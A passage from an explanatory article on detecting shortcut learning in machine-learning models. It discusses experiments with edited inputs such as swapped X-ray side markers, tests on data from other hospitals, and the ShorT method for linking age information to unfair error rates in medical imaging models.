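The certificate also doesn't show that a successful flexible model uses the outline. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), a study of a scanned-document benchmark, recommends a partial remedy, which is to include a model that has not seen the training distribution. If a network trained on other leaf collections scored 85% on the new photographs and one trained on this dataset scored 90%, clues specific to the dataset might explain the 5-point difference, but so might better knowledge of these leaves. The comparison fails if both collections contain the same shortcut.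 For example, versions of CLIP that had never trained on ImageNet still associated watermarks with cartons.

### Altered items, outside data and changed correlations

Further experiments can strengthen a certificate. Those with altered items usually add the most, because they test whether a particular model relies on a particular feature. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, the researchers suspected that the model was using the small markers that label the left or right side of the body on chest X-rays. These markers looked different in the COVID-19 images because those images came from other sources. Replacing an X-ray's marker with one typical of the COVID-19 images raised the model's estimate that the patient had COVID-19, and the opposite swap lowered it. Swapping random patches of the same size had a smaller effect, so editing alone didn't explain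 the change.

The strength of a negative result with altered items depends on the alteration and the model. In *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut*, Xin (2026) studied multiple-choice training questions in which a person wrote the correct option and a language model wrote the others. A classifier using five surface statistics could tell the human-written options from the model-written ones slightly better than chance (an AUC of 0.562). Xin then trained one small language model on the original questions and another on a version with every option reworded. To test whether the models relied on the difference in writing, Xin took reworded test questions and put back one of the original wrong options. Accuracy fell by 2.1 points for the model trained on the original questions and 2.7 for the other, so training on the original questions did not seem to have taught the model to use the difference.

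However, the two models scored only 28.3% and 29.9% on the original test questions, where guessing gives 25%, so they had barely learned the task. The alteration also seems unsuitable, because the restored option was machine-written and a learned preference for human writing would not lead a model to select it. Xin acknowledges that the training was short, with one run per model, and that longer training might give a different result.

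Researchers can test models on outside data without first suspecting a particular feature. The COVID-19 models lost half of their predictive performance when the researchers tested them on X-rays from other hospitals. Performance fell by a similar amount for simpler models and for models trained on the second collection and tested on the first. A large drop suggests a problem, but a change in the patients or the labels could also cause the drop. To check one such explanation, the researchers counted an image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it, and the drop remained.

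If performance does not drop on outside data, the result is harder to interpret, because that data may contain the same shortcut. Networks could identify a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both collections, and differences in how patients were positioned also carried over. The paper concludes that real signs of disease accounted for only a minority of the models' performance. This is plausible, but the researchers did not measure how much each shared clue contributed.

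An auditor can also leave the items unchanged and vary how strongly a suspected feature correlates with the label. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, combined this with a method called ShorT. They trained networks to detect effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, in chest X-rays. A second output predicted the patient's age, and they strengthened or reversed its influence during training to produce 125 networks that retained different amounts of information about age. They then checked whether the networks that retained more age information also had error rates that varied more with age. They count such an effect as a shortcut if it makes a model less fair without considerably improving its performance.

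Repeats of the experiment used subsets of the X-rays with a stronger or weaker link between age and effusion, and photographs of skin conditions. A negative correlation in the table means that networks with more information about age were less fair.

| Task and dataset | Age difference between patients with and without the condition | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, balanced by age | Approximately none | 0.116 | 0.218 |
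| Effusion, original | 3.1 years | −0.224 | 0.016 |
| Effusion, stronger link with age | 11.2 years | −0.668 | Below 0.001 |
| Acne | 18.6 years | −0.177 | 0.075 |

For effusion, the effect grows as the link between age and the label strengthens, which is more convincing than a single significant result. The experiment also shows why finding an attribute in a model's representations doesn't prove that the model relies on it. Among networks that could predict age about equally well, performance varied by 1.6% per decade of age after training on the balanced data and by 47% after training on the data with the stronger link. Cajas and colleagues give the same warning about the traces their software detects. Both methods also need records of the attribute, so they can't find a shortcut that nobody has labelled.

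Brown, Tomasev and colleagues conclude that shortcut learning does not seem to explain the unequal performance on acne, because the correlation there was not statistically significant. But the acne result leaves the question open, because its correlation of −0.177 is close to the −0.224 that they accept as evidence of a shortcut in the original X-rays, and chance could easily produce a difference that small.
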